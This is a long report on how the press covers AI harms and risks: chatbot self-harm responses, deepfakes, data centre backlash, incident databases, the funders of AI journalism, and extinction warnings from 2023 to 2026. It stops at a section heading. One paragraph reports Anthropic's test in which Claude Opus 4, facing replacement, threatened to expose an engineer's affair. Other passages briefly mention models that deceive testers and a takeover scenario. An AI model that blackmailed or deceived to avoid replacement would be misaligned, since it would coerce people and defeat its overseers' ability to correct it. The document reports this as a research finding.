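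Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how often chatbots respond badly, using data OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI had found that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to American users of all the main chatbots, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how many replies were poor.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
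|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations with a poor response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share with a poor response | 60% | 33% |

If these figures are right, the total number of bad responses rose while each conversation became safer. A newspaper reader would have noticed only more stories. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and it relies on OpenAI's own measurements. Mengesha and colleagues gave a probability of only about 59 percent to their conclusion that exposure was rising while the harm per conversation fell. The 4 million and the three cases also measure different things, because a poor response is far more common than a death and usually less serious.

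Sexual deepfakes have also gone through regulators and legislatures. Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation. The story had victims who could speak for themselves, a product anybody could test, and a famous owner in Elon Musk. Ofcom's investigation also gave reporters a pending decision to follow.

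Deepfakes can produce political news even when nobody knows who made them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Incidents with no known developer or user, most of them deepfakes, seemed to prompt the greatest demand for new laws. By contrast, many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses. A demand for legislation leads to bills, votes and then deadlines. The Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025, gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing intimate images posted without consent.

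### Data centres and the local agenda

A data centre takes years to build, like Galtung and Ruge's dam, but it gets into the news long before it opens because the approval process creates events to report. A developer applies for permission, residents speak at a public meeting, and a council votes. The local electricity company may then ask regulators for permission to raise prices.

In August 2025, for instance, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a data centre complex called Project Blue. Local papers that can't spare a reporter to cover AI often have one who attends council meetings, and that reporter can write about water, noise or electricity bills without having an opinion on superintelligence.

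Elections add more dates. In November 2025 voters in Georgia removed two members of the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a major issue. By the summer of 2026 the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro, had moved to pause or restrict data centre development, though both had earlier welcomed it. This comes from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, a Fortune analysis of 10 September 2026 that also collects figures on the backlash:

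| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Say building data centres rapidly is not a good thing (Reuters/Ipsos) | 64% |
| Worry about higher electricity rates (Reuters/Ipsos) | 77% |
| Oppose a data centre in their area (Gallup; Economist/YouGov) | 71% or more in both |
| Projects blocked or delayed by local opposition, January to March 2026 (Data Center Watch) | at least 75, worth about $130 billion |

According to Lichtenberg, three organisations found that public opinion on data centres shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. These figures are secondhand. Fortune discloses that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article and that an editor checked the result. The polls also asked different questions, and someone can support building data centres nationally but oppose one nearby.

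The project count combines blocked projects, which may never open, with delayed ones, which may open a few months late. The $130 billion total averages about $1.7 billion for each of the 75 projects, but a handful of very large sites could account for much of it. It is also hard to tell whether residents stopped a project or the developer had trouble with money or power supplies. These uncertainties hardly matter for news coverage, because each project is a local story with people on both sides.

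The environmental costs of AI were the least reported of six categories in the 27-country count that ended in October 2024, although data centres were already using a great deal of electricity and water. Coverage has grown since then, apparently because developers proposed many more data centres close to people who vote and pay bills. No later count shows by how much, but the subject was being reported well beyond the science pages by 2026.

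### Databases built from the news

Two public databases of AI harms, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, depend mainly on news reports, so comparing press coverage with them is not a reliable way to find out which harms the press neglects. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm.

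Suppose biased software wrongly refuses 990 people a loan and chatbots injure ten people. Journalists report two of the refusals and eight of the injuries. In a database built from those ten reports, chatbot injuries will make up 80 percent of the entries, although they were 1 percent of the cases. A researcher who compares newspaper coverage with the database will find that they match and may conclude that the press covers these harms in the right proportions, even though the 988 unreported refusals are missing from both.

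Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them. Most contributors told the database's staff that they send in articles they happen to have read. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles, and it may list reports on the same event as separate entries if they appear more than four days apart. A lawsuit can therefore appear as three incidents if it makes news when the parents file it, when a judge rules and when the company settles.

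Errors in the news can also enter the monitor. In June 2026 it recorded OECD's *AI-Driven Job Losses Reshape Global Media Industry* (2026) as an incident, with an AI-generated explanation that AI had caused the loss of over 54,000 jobs in the American media industry. Challenger's count for all American industries in 2025 was 54,836. Media companies announced only 17,163 cuts for any reason in the first eleven months of that year, according to Blumenfeld. A person or program probably mistook the national total for the media industry's. The international database thus presented employers' own explanations for layoffs as a documented harm.

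The circularity also affects research on news coverage. For their six-country study of AI news, Allaham and colleagues took nine of their 40 search terms from 2,724 articles about 529 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and the rest from The New York Times. Both sources reflect what journalists had already written about, so a type of harm that reporters had never connected with AI would be hard to find with these terms.

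AI incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents. OpenAI is linked to more of those incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Google's parent, Alphabet. This may be because OpenAI's products cause more harm, or because stories with ChatGPT in the headline are easier to sell.

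Trends are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. People report more incidents when the public pays more attention to AI, even if the systems are no more dangerous. But journalists stop writing about a kind of failure once it becomes routine, so it disappears from the database. The second effect is probably much larger, according to the proposal.

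These databases are still useful because they prove that particular harms have happened and give a minimum count. To find out what the press misses, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from news reports, such as public surveys, software audits or company data. OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure is company data, and outsiders can't check it.

### Present against future, or event against process?

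Some present harms get very little coverage and some future ones get a lot, although people who want more attention for present harms often describe the choice as one between the present and a speculative future. The table sorts several harms by whether they are already happening and whether they produce events with specific dates.

| | Produces dated events | Builds up with few events |
|---|---|---|
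| Already happening | Lawsuits over chatbot deaths, deepfake scandals | Biased credit scores, emotional dependence on chatbots |
| Still to come | Layoffs scheduled for next month, planned data centres | Extinction, a gradual loss of human control |

Editors do not seem to choose stories mainly because the harm is happening now, since both harms in the top right appear to get little coverage. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes, which they consider unlikely to reach an incident database.

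*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise points out that harms that develop slowly, such as becoming dependent on a chatbot, seldom produce an event that anyone could report. Some databases exclude these harms by definition. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew on two that define an incident as a single event, one of which also requires the event to be sudden, so a gradual loss of critical thinking would not qualify for either.

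News coverage fits this pattern. Allaham and colleagues counted seven kinds of risk in news from six countries, and the category for over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency appeared least often. The future harms in the bottom left, by contrast, make news easily. None of the workers on Blake's December list had lost their jobs when the article appeared, and residents fight data centres that are still only planning applications.

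Coverage of statistical discrimination is harder to explain. The harm builds up slowly across thousands of decisions, yet it appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk in the 27-country count. Part of the explanation is that journalists' investigations became news events. In 2016 ProPublica analysed COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In the Netherlands, reporters helped expose how the tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Both investigations took a great deal of work and depended on records of past decisions. Reporters have no such records for extinction because it has not happened, so the difference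 between present and future harms does matter here.

Even a specific event doesn't always get coverage. Sexual deepfakes are now so common that Mengesha and colleagues think surveys would measure them better than reports of individual cases. In 2023, a national news bulletin might have led with a story about a pupil who made fake nudes of a schoolmate. A few years later, a similar story may get that prominence only if it involves a celebrity, a death or a chatbot owned by Elon Musk.

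The difference between events and gradual processes therefore explains more of the pattern than the difference between present and future harms, but the events have to be unusual, or an institution has to keep announcing them. Labour law, courts and planning rules lead to regular announcements about job losses, chatbot harms and data centres. The closest equivalent for extinction risk would be compulsory reports of AI systems escaping human control. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to report such events to the state, but it doesn't require anyone to make the reports public.

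## Who supplies AI stories, and what do they want?

Because there are no compulsory public reports of AI systems escaping control, journalists mostly learn about that danger from people who choose to talk about it. Some work for AI companies, and others work for research and campaign groups with wealthy donors or for institutes that think the press should be writing about something else. All of them want something from the coverage, and many publishers also have money at stake.

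### Company voices in the news

The best-known count of sources is Brennen and Nielsen's 2018 study *An Industry-Led Debate*, which examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. Most of these industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, and about one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

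A newer study found a similar pattern. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined The New York Times' AI coverage from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. People from civil society organisations made up 3.5 percent of those mentioned. Industry's share did not necessarily double between the two studies, because Barakat covered a single American newspaper and doesn't say how many articles were in the sample.

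Barakat also noticed that several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another introduced a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Articles tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics, whatever they said.

Even the academics in the news often have company ties. The Reuters Institute's 2019 follow-up to the British study, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, covered the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16 percent with an industry affiliation received 64.8 percent of the news mentions but 18.3 percent of the academic citations. Twelve people accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the mentions. Companies may have made these academics famous or may have hired them after they became famous.

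Journalists told researchers that they kept calling the same people because finding a new source takes time and the new source may turn out to be dull. Some reporters also admitted reusing quotes from other outlets or from press releases, so one appearance in the news can lead to several more. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) describes similar habits in Brazil, where much of the coverage repeated product announcements and the two specialist technology sites in the study largely avoided social issues.

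Reliance on companies can also affect which risks reporters hear about. A company decides when to release a model, who may test it early and which of its researchers may give interviews. If it has studied whether the model deceives people or helps with biological weapons, it can offer a reporter a finished document and someone to explain it. It has less reason to volunteer evidence that its software treats loan applicants unfairly, because that evidence could be used in a lawsuit. Company sources will therefore probably talk more readily about dramatic future dangers than about present harms that embarrass the company.

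The counts don't support this very well, since discrimination and privacy both ranked above existential risk in the 27-country study. Company sources usually seem to have led to the cheerful coverage Nielsen described, most of it from before ChatGPT. In Canada, for example, researchers found very few critical voices in the established media.

### Are extinction warnings a form of advertising?

Many critics think AI companies benefit when the press reports that AI could kill everyone. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could impress investors and customers. Fear of a future superintelligence could also lead governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow and that leave today's products alone. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that hype about an AI apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. Prévost says the media panic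 of September 2026 greatly pleased the industry.

Some evidence supports the part about rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked American senators to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems, and two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. A licence costs a start-up proportionately more than it costs OpenAI. But it is an inference that Altman signed the warning to bring about licensing, and OpenAI's later conduct fits it poorly. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

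OpenAI may have wanted rules only as long as it expected to write them. But if asking for regulation and opposing it both count as evidence of the same scheme, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the scheme's existence.

OpenAI has also acted as if it dislikes frightening stories. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes an effort by OpenAI and its allies to improve the industry's dark image in the media, including by hiring experienced political staff. The advertising theory fits Anthropic better, because a reputation for taking the danger seriously sets it apart from its competitors. Its chief executive and senior researchers regularly give numerical estimates of the chance of catastrophe. They could still believe those estimates, and the danger could be real, even if the warnings help the company.

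Many of the people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers without having to consider the company. Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton signed the extinction statement, built his career at a university. Kohout (2026) recounts in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* that the warning behind the September 2026 headlines came from a researcher who had quit, although a current Anthropic employee publicly backed him.

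Some former employees have risked a lot to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he is right. Former employees can also have interests of their own, such as a book, a new organisation or a reputation for foresight.

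How much a speaker's motive should matter depends on what supports the claim. If Anthropic reports that one of its models deceived testers in an experiment, outside researchers can run a similar test, and the result will not depend on Anthropic's finances. When Dario Amodei estimates the chance that things go very badly, there is no experiment to repeat, and readers are asked to trust his judgement. It is reasonable for them to know that he runs an AI company, though this doesn't tell them whether his estimate is too high or too low.

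### The Tarbell Center and its donors

Donors who fear an AI catastrophe pay for research institutes, campaigns and, increasingly, journalism. The most disputed recipient is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022. Its staff wrote some of the complaints about thin AI coverage. According to the center's *Fellowship*, fellows spend three months in training and nine months in a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review.

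Manifund's public database of AI safety grants lists about $26 million in donations to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism between 2022 and 2026.

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 88.9% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8.1% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2.3% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | $39,193 | 0.2% |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn co-founded Skype. The "EA" in the third name stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity.

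In late 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. One was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks and had given money to Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then quietly added a disclosure to the article. Tani notes that OpenAI complained about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself.

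NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start. But nobody has shown that the connection changed the story, and the institute's donation was well under 1 percent of Tarbell's income. The center's director, Cillian Crosson, says Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at NBC, Bloomberg and the publisher of The Verge told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Semafor, where Tani works, once took on a fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

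The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made the conservative case against the fellowship. Its reporter reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The examples include deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, data centres' energy use and chatbots that could encourage self-harm or eating disorders. Only one example, about models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the argument for extinction risk.

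If the donors hoped to fill the news with stories about extinction, they don't seem to have succeeded. But the Examiner published no totals and didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who may well write about the same things. That comparison would be the obvious way to find out whether the funding changes the stories.

Donors can affect the news by paying for more reporters on one subject, and a rule against interfering with articles doesn't prevent this. The Examiner notes that NBC took on its fellow about a month before it announced major layoffs. An editor facing layoffs gets an AI reporter almost free, while a local government reporter costs a full salary.

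Tarbell is about to have much more of this kind of influence. In October 2026 it pledged to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first $480,000 goes to "Machine Gods", a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton present for the American public broadcaster NPR, and another $250,000 goes to an NPR desk that covers AI, politics and money (Editor and Publisher, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Tarbell's grants over the previous four years totaled about $400,000.

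*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes two "firewalls", one between the donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Its published funding priorities include reporting on the leading AI companies and their influence on American politics. These are good subjects for journalism, but Tarbell's donors and OpenAI are political opponents on them, so readers should know about the funding even if the firewalls work perfectly.

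### What Weiss-Blatt and Torres think reporters miss

Nirit Weiss-Blatt complains in Freethink that journalists quote warnings of catastrophe but seldom say who funds the people giving them. She names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, as the biggest donors, and holds them responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. She wants reporters to ask who is giving each warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work.

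Much of the money is on record. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. Weiss-Blatt's claim that the press rarely mentions the donors is harder to assess, because she bases it on her own search for coverage rather than a count. Politico published a series of critical stories about Open Philanthropy in 2023, and Semafor and the Washington Examiner have since written about Tarbell's backers. But those stories were investigations into funding, and a short item about a new warning may still leave the donor out.

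Weiss-Blatt also implies that money explains why the warnings spread. Money does pay for staff, reports and press officers, but the ideas are older than the largest fortune behind them, which came from Facebook. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, four years before Facebook existed. Donors often look for people who already agree with them, so a grant is poor evidence that the recipient holds an opinion because of the money. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, so he was no longer a donor when the extinction debate reached the front pages.

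Émile Torres focuses more on ideology. "The Media Is Failing Us", from November 2026, lists seven questions that Torres thinks every journalist on this beat should be able to answer. The first is about TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies. They include transhumanism, which favours using technology to transform human beings; effective altruism; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Torres argues that these ideologies share a goal of replacing humanity with "posthumans", many of them digital, who would spread through the universe. Torres says that every major company in the race to superintelligence emerged from this movement, and that most reporters don't know this.

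Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 and contributed heavily to the academic literature on existential risk. That background makes Torres's description of the movement's ideas worth reading, although people who leave a movement don't always describe it generously. Torres's newsletter also depends on paying subscribers.

The overlap between the movement and the companies is well documented, partly because members boast about it. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as writing that the forum's ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. Torres claims more than influence, though, and a founder who reads LessWrong can also want to make money or beat Google.

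Torres concludes that humanity would die out even if superintelligence did exactly what its makers wanted, but this depends partly on what counts as dying out. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), the posthumans are supposed to be transformed versions of us, people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Someone who thinks an uploaded person is still a person would not call that extinction. Others would be horrified, and would have good reason to want journalists to ask AI executives whether this is the plan.

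Reporters can ask that question and still take warnings about misaligned AI seriously. The argument that a superintelligent system might pursue the wrong goals doesn't depend on wanting digital minds or colonies in space, so a person can worry about losing control of AI while rejecting the whole TESCREAL programme.

Torres also makes the advertising theory harder to believe. Torres says people founded the AI companies because they believed in superintelligence, and that profit became important only after ChatGPT. If so, at least some of their warnings are probably sincere. Critics who think executives don't believe their own extinction warnings often appear on the same side of the debate as critics who worry that executives do believe them.

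When Jacob Coxon dominated the headlines in September, Torres wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) of "what appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicise Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The case is linked to a public relations firm, but campaigners use such firms for almost every cause, including ones Torres supports.

### Who pays the critics?

Researchers who concentrate on present harms have donors too. Humanity AI, a joint fund of ten American foundations, gave $500,000 each to the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), two of the best-known critics of AI companies. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* also lists $500,000 for TechEquity, the group that reviewed studies of AI and jobs. The ten foundations include Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, whose money comes from the founder of eBay,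 so technology fortunes support both camps.

There are also personal links. DAIR's founder, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, devised the TESCREAL label with Torres. Barakat's count of voices in The New York Times appeared on the website Tech Policy Press, which received $300,000 from the MacArthur Foundation in 2024 and $600,000 in 2026, according to the foundation's *Tech Policy Press*. These links don't make the count wrong, and anyone with access to the newspaper's archive could repeat it.

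Humanity AI also gave $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center, which runs a rival to Tarbell's fellowship. Nine journalists from five continents joined the Center's program in September 2026 to investigate data centres, surveillance and the AI models that governments use. Each receives up to $25,000, so the group will get at most $225,000, less than Tarbell is giving to one desk at NPR.

The Pulitzer Center is more open than Tarbell about what it thinks of extinction stories. Its announcement, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), accuses large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". A Pulitzer fellow might wonder whether an investigation into how well a laboratory controls its most capable models would be welcome, and a Tarbell fellow might avoid a story about exaggerated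 safety fears, but both suggestions are speculative. Both programmes openly choose subjects, but there is no evidence that either has altered a reporter's findings.

### Publishers with something to gain or lose

News companies report on AI developers while selling them articles, taking their grants or suing them. By January 2025 OpenAI had ties with 19 publishers and journalism organisations, including the Associated Press, The Atlantic and Le Monde, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). OpenAI's deal with Axios, which funds newsrooms in Pittsburgh and three other cities, was the first in which it paid for newsrooms directly. Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had earlier mocked media companies for "begging OpenAI and Google for money".

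OpenAI also supports journalism through intermediaries. In September 2026 it added $10 million to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which owns The Philadelphia Inquirer. Half of that was credit for OpenAI's own products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The funding helps local newspapers build AI tools and doesn't pay reporters to cover AI, but it gives the newspapers a reason to stay on good terms with a company they may need to investigate.

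Other publishers, including The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital, have sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and would benefit if the public saw AI companies as thieves. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) mentions these lawsuits, discloses Axios' own agreement with OpenAI and states that Axios has editorial independence, so readers can take the agreement into account. TIME has had ties to several sides at once, having signed a content deal with OpenAI in 2024 and employed four Tarbell fellows.

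It isn't obvious whether these lawsuits and licence deals would increase or reduce coverage of extinction. A publisher that is suing an AI company gains most from stories about copying, which is a present harm. A publisher that depends on licence fees might prefer not to upset the industry at all. Yet Axios, an OpenAI partner, published Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment and gave the extinction debate prominent coverage in September 2026. Both stories featured people from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so they don't prove that Axios would be equally hard on OpenAI.

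The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, a few days before Barakat's sample begins, yet two-thirds of the people the newspaper quoted on AI in that sample worked for technology companies. Reporters' need for sources who know the technology seems to have mattered more than their employer's lawsuit. The effect of the licensing deals is largely unknown. Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), based on interviews with 134 news workers at 35 organisations, warned that researchers had paid too little attention to the news industry's dependence on technology companies. Publishers have signed many more deals since.

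## Which extinction warnings broke through before September 2026, and which did not?

Between March 2023 and August 2026, people who build or study AI warned the public at least a dozen times about extinction or losing control of AI. Most of these warnings dropped out of the general news within days. The spring 2023 warnings lasted longer, partly because they had famous signatories and ChatGPT was new. After that, the stories that lasted were about what an AI system had done, and journalists covered most of them as hacking stories.

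Famous people gave such warnings well before ChatGPT. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) describes a newspaper archive search on 8 June 2023 that found about 200 articles in British newspapers mentioning both AI and "existential risk", the earliest from 2007. That is an average of roughly a dozen a year across all the papers in the archive, although the search missed articles that used other words, such as "extinction".

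### Three warnings in ten weeks

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Musk. The total later passed 30,000, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), which the institute's director wrote a year after the open letter.

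The letter gave broadcasters a reason to interview researchers who had worked on the subject for years. *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, lists appearances on three BBC programmes and an interview with The Irish Times. Nerlich recalls that some tabloids called CSER the centre for Terminator studies when it was set up in 2012.

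American officials were less interested. The White House's transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), shows that the 30 March briefing opened with Russia's detention of the reporter Evan Gershkovich. Later, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed and remarked on Doocy's delivery, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. She then said that the administration had "a comprehensive process in place".

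No leading company paused. Six months later, Euronews (2023) noted that Meta and Anthropic had released new models. But the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, said the press coverage and the new urgency in governments had exceeded the organisers' expectations.

On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the paper that he used to think general AI was decades away and no longer did. Journalists already called him a "godfather of AI", which gave them a ready-made headline. He didn't win his Nobel prize until October 2024, so it can't explain the first wave of coverage, though it probably helped keep his warning in the news.

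The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. Its organiser, the Center for AI Safety, kept it to 22 words because the signatories disagreed about what the danger looked like and how to stop it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". *Q&A* (2023), a Columbia Journalism Review interview with the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes his remark.

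The organisers also supplied a headline that made a stronger claim than the statement. The signatories had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", but two dangers can both deserve priority without being equally large.

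The statement drew criticism the same day. In the Bulletin, Goudarzi (2023) quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who compared the signatories to people shouting "Look a monster!" to distract attention from their own practices, such as data theft and wasteful energy use. In *Existential Risk?*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but he also noted the "widespread media coverage". Two weeks after the statement, Heaven was still explaining the wave of warnings to readers of MIT Technology Review in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*.

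The statement also came out while Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was preparing a summit on AI safety. The summit took place on 1 and 2 November, so for five months reporters who wanted to return to the subject had an upcoming event to write about. The last headline in Nerlich's British search, from The Times, was "US will join Sunak summit to rein in 'existential' AI risk". In September Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the pause letter, told reporters that he was "pretty hopeful" about the British process, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

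### A resignation, a scenario and a book

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that researched how to control AI systems smarter than people. On 17 May 2024, days after resigning, Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company who led the team with Leike, left the same week.

The story had insiders, a quarrel with an employer and a memorable phrase, but Lichtenberg thinks that much of the public saw it as an internal corporate story, a sequel to OpenAI's brief firing of Sam Altman the previous November. It also had to compete for coverage with a new OpenAI dispute, after the actress Scarlett Johansson accused the company on 20 May of giving ChatGPT a voice like her own. Five senators wrote to Altman about safety and employees' freedom to speak, but only in July, and their letter did not put Leike's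 warning back in the headlines.

The main warnings of 2025 were written works. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, came out on 3 April. It described month by month how AI might take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone. The New York Times wrote about it that day, but Donald Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the day before, and they dominated the news for weeks. Even so, Vice President JD Vance mentioned in a May interview with a Times columnist that he had read it, and he worried that China would not pause if America did.

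Later that month Anthropic published a safety report alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test the company gave the model invented emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The test was designed to leave it few other options, and nobody was harmed, but a machine attempting blackmail is easy to describe in a headline. The BBC and many others covered it, and CBS's *60 Minutes* retold the story in November. Most of this coverage presented a disturbing anecdote about one product. Connecting that anecdote to human extinction requires an argument, and a short news item has little room for one.

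Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried to supply that argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. The book, whose title is itself an extinction warning, became a bestseller. Much of the attention came in reviews, opinion columns and long interviews. A Carnegie Endowment podcast introduced it as the "blockbuster new book that everyone in the AI world is debating", and it may not have reached far beyond that world. On public radio, WNYC's talk-show segment *Warnings From an AI Doomsayer* opened by contrasting such fears with Altman's optimism, so listeners heard the warning as one side of a debate.

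In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again used famous signatories to draw attention. More than 800 people signed its call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. *FLI Urges Pause; Industry Issues Responsible AI Guidance*, a short news summary, lists Prince Harry, Meghan, Richard Branson and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak alongside Hinton. The letter got international coverage, but no government acted on it.

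### "The world is in peril"

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. His public resignation letter warned that the "world is in peril" from a "whole series of interconnected crises", including AI. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* called the warning "cryptic".

The same article also covered Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who had resigned that week over the company's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and a Super Bowl commercial in which Anthropic mocked those ads. Sharma's letter was thus one item in a story about industry departures and a marketing feud. A month later, researchers at the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy asked why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse.

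Reported view counts for Sharma's warning differ widely. Lichtenberg reports about 1 million views in 48 hours, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post, while another press report gives 14 million for Sharma's. Both figures for Sharma could be right, because the higher one may come from a later date. Leike's total falls between them but has no stated period, so it can't be compared fairly with either.

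X counts a view when a logged-in user's screen shows a post, and may count the same person more than once, so views don't show how many people read a news story. Many people who see extinction warnings there already follow AI researchers. Hinton's warning went out through The New York Times, so a comparison based on X would make one of the most widely reported warnings look small.

### Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

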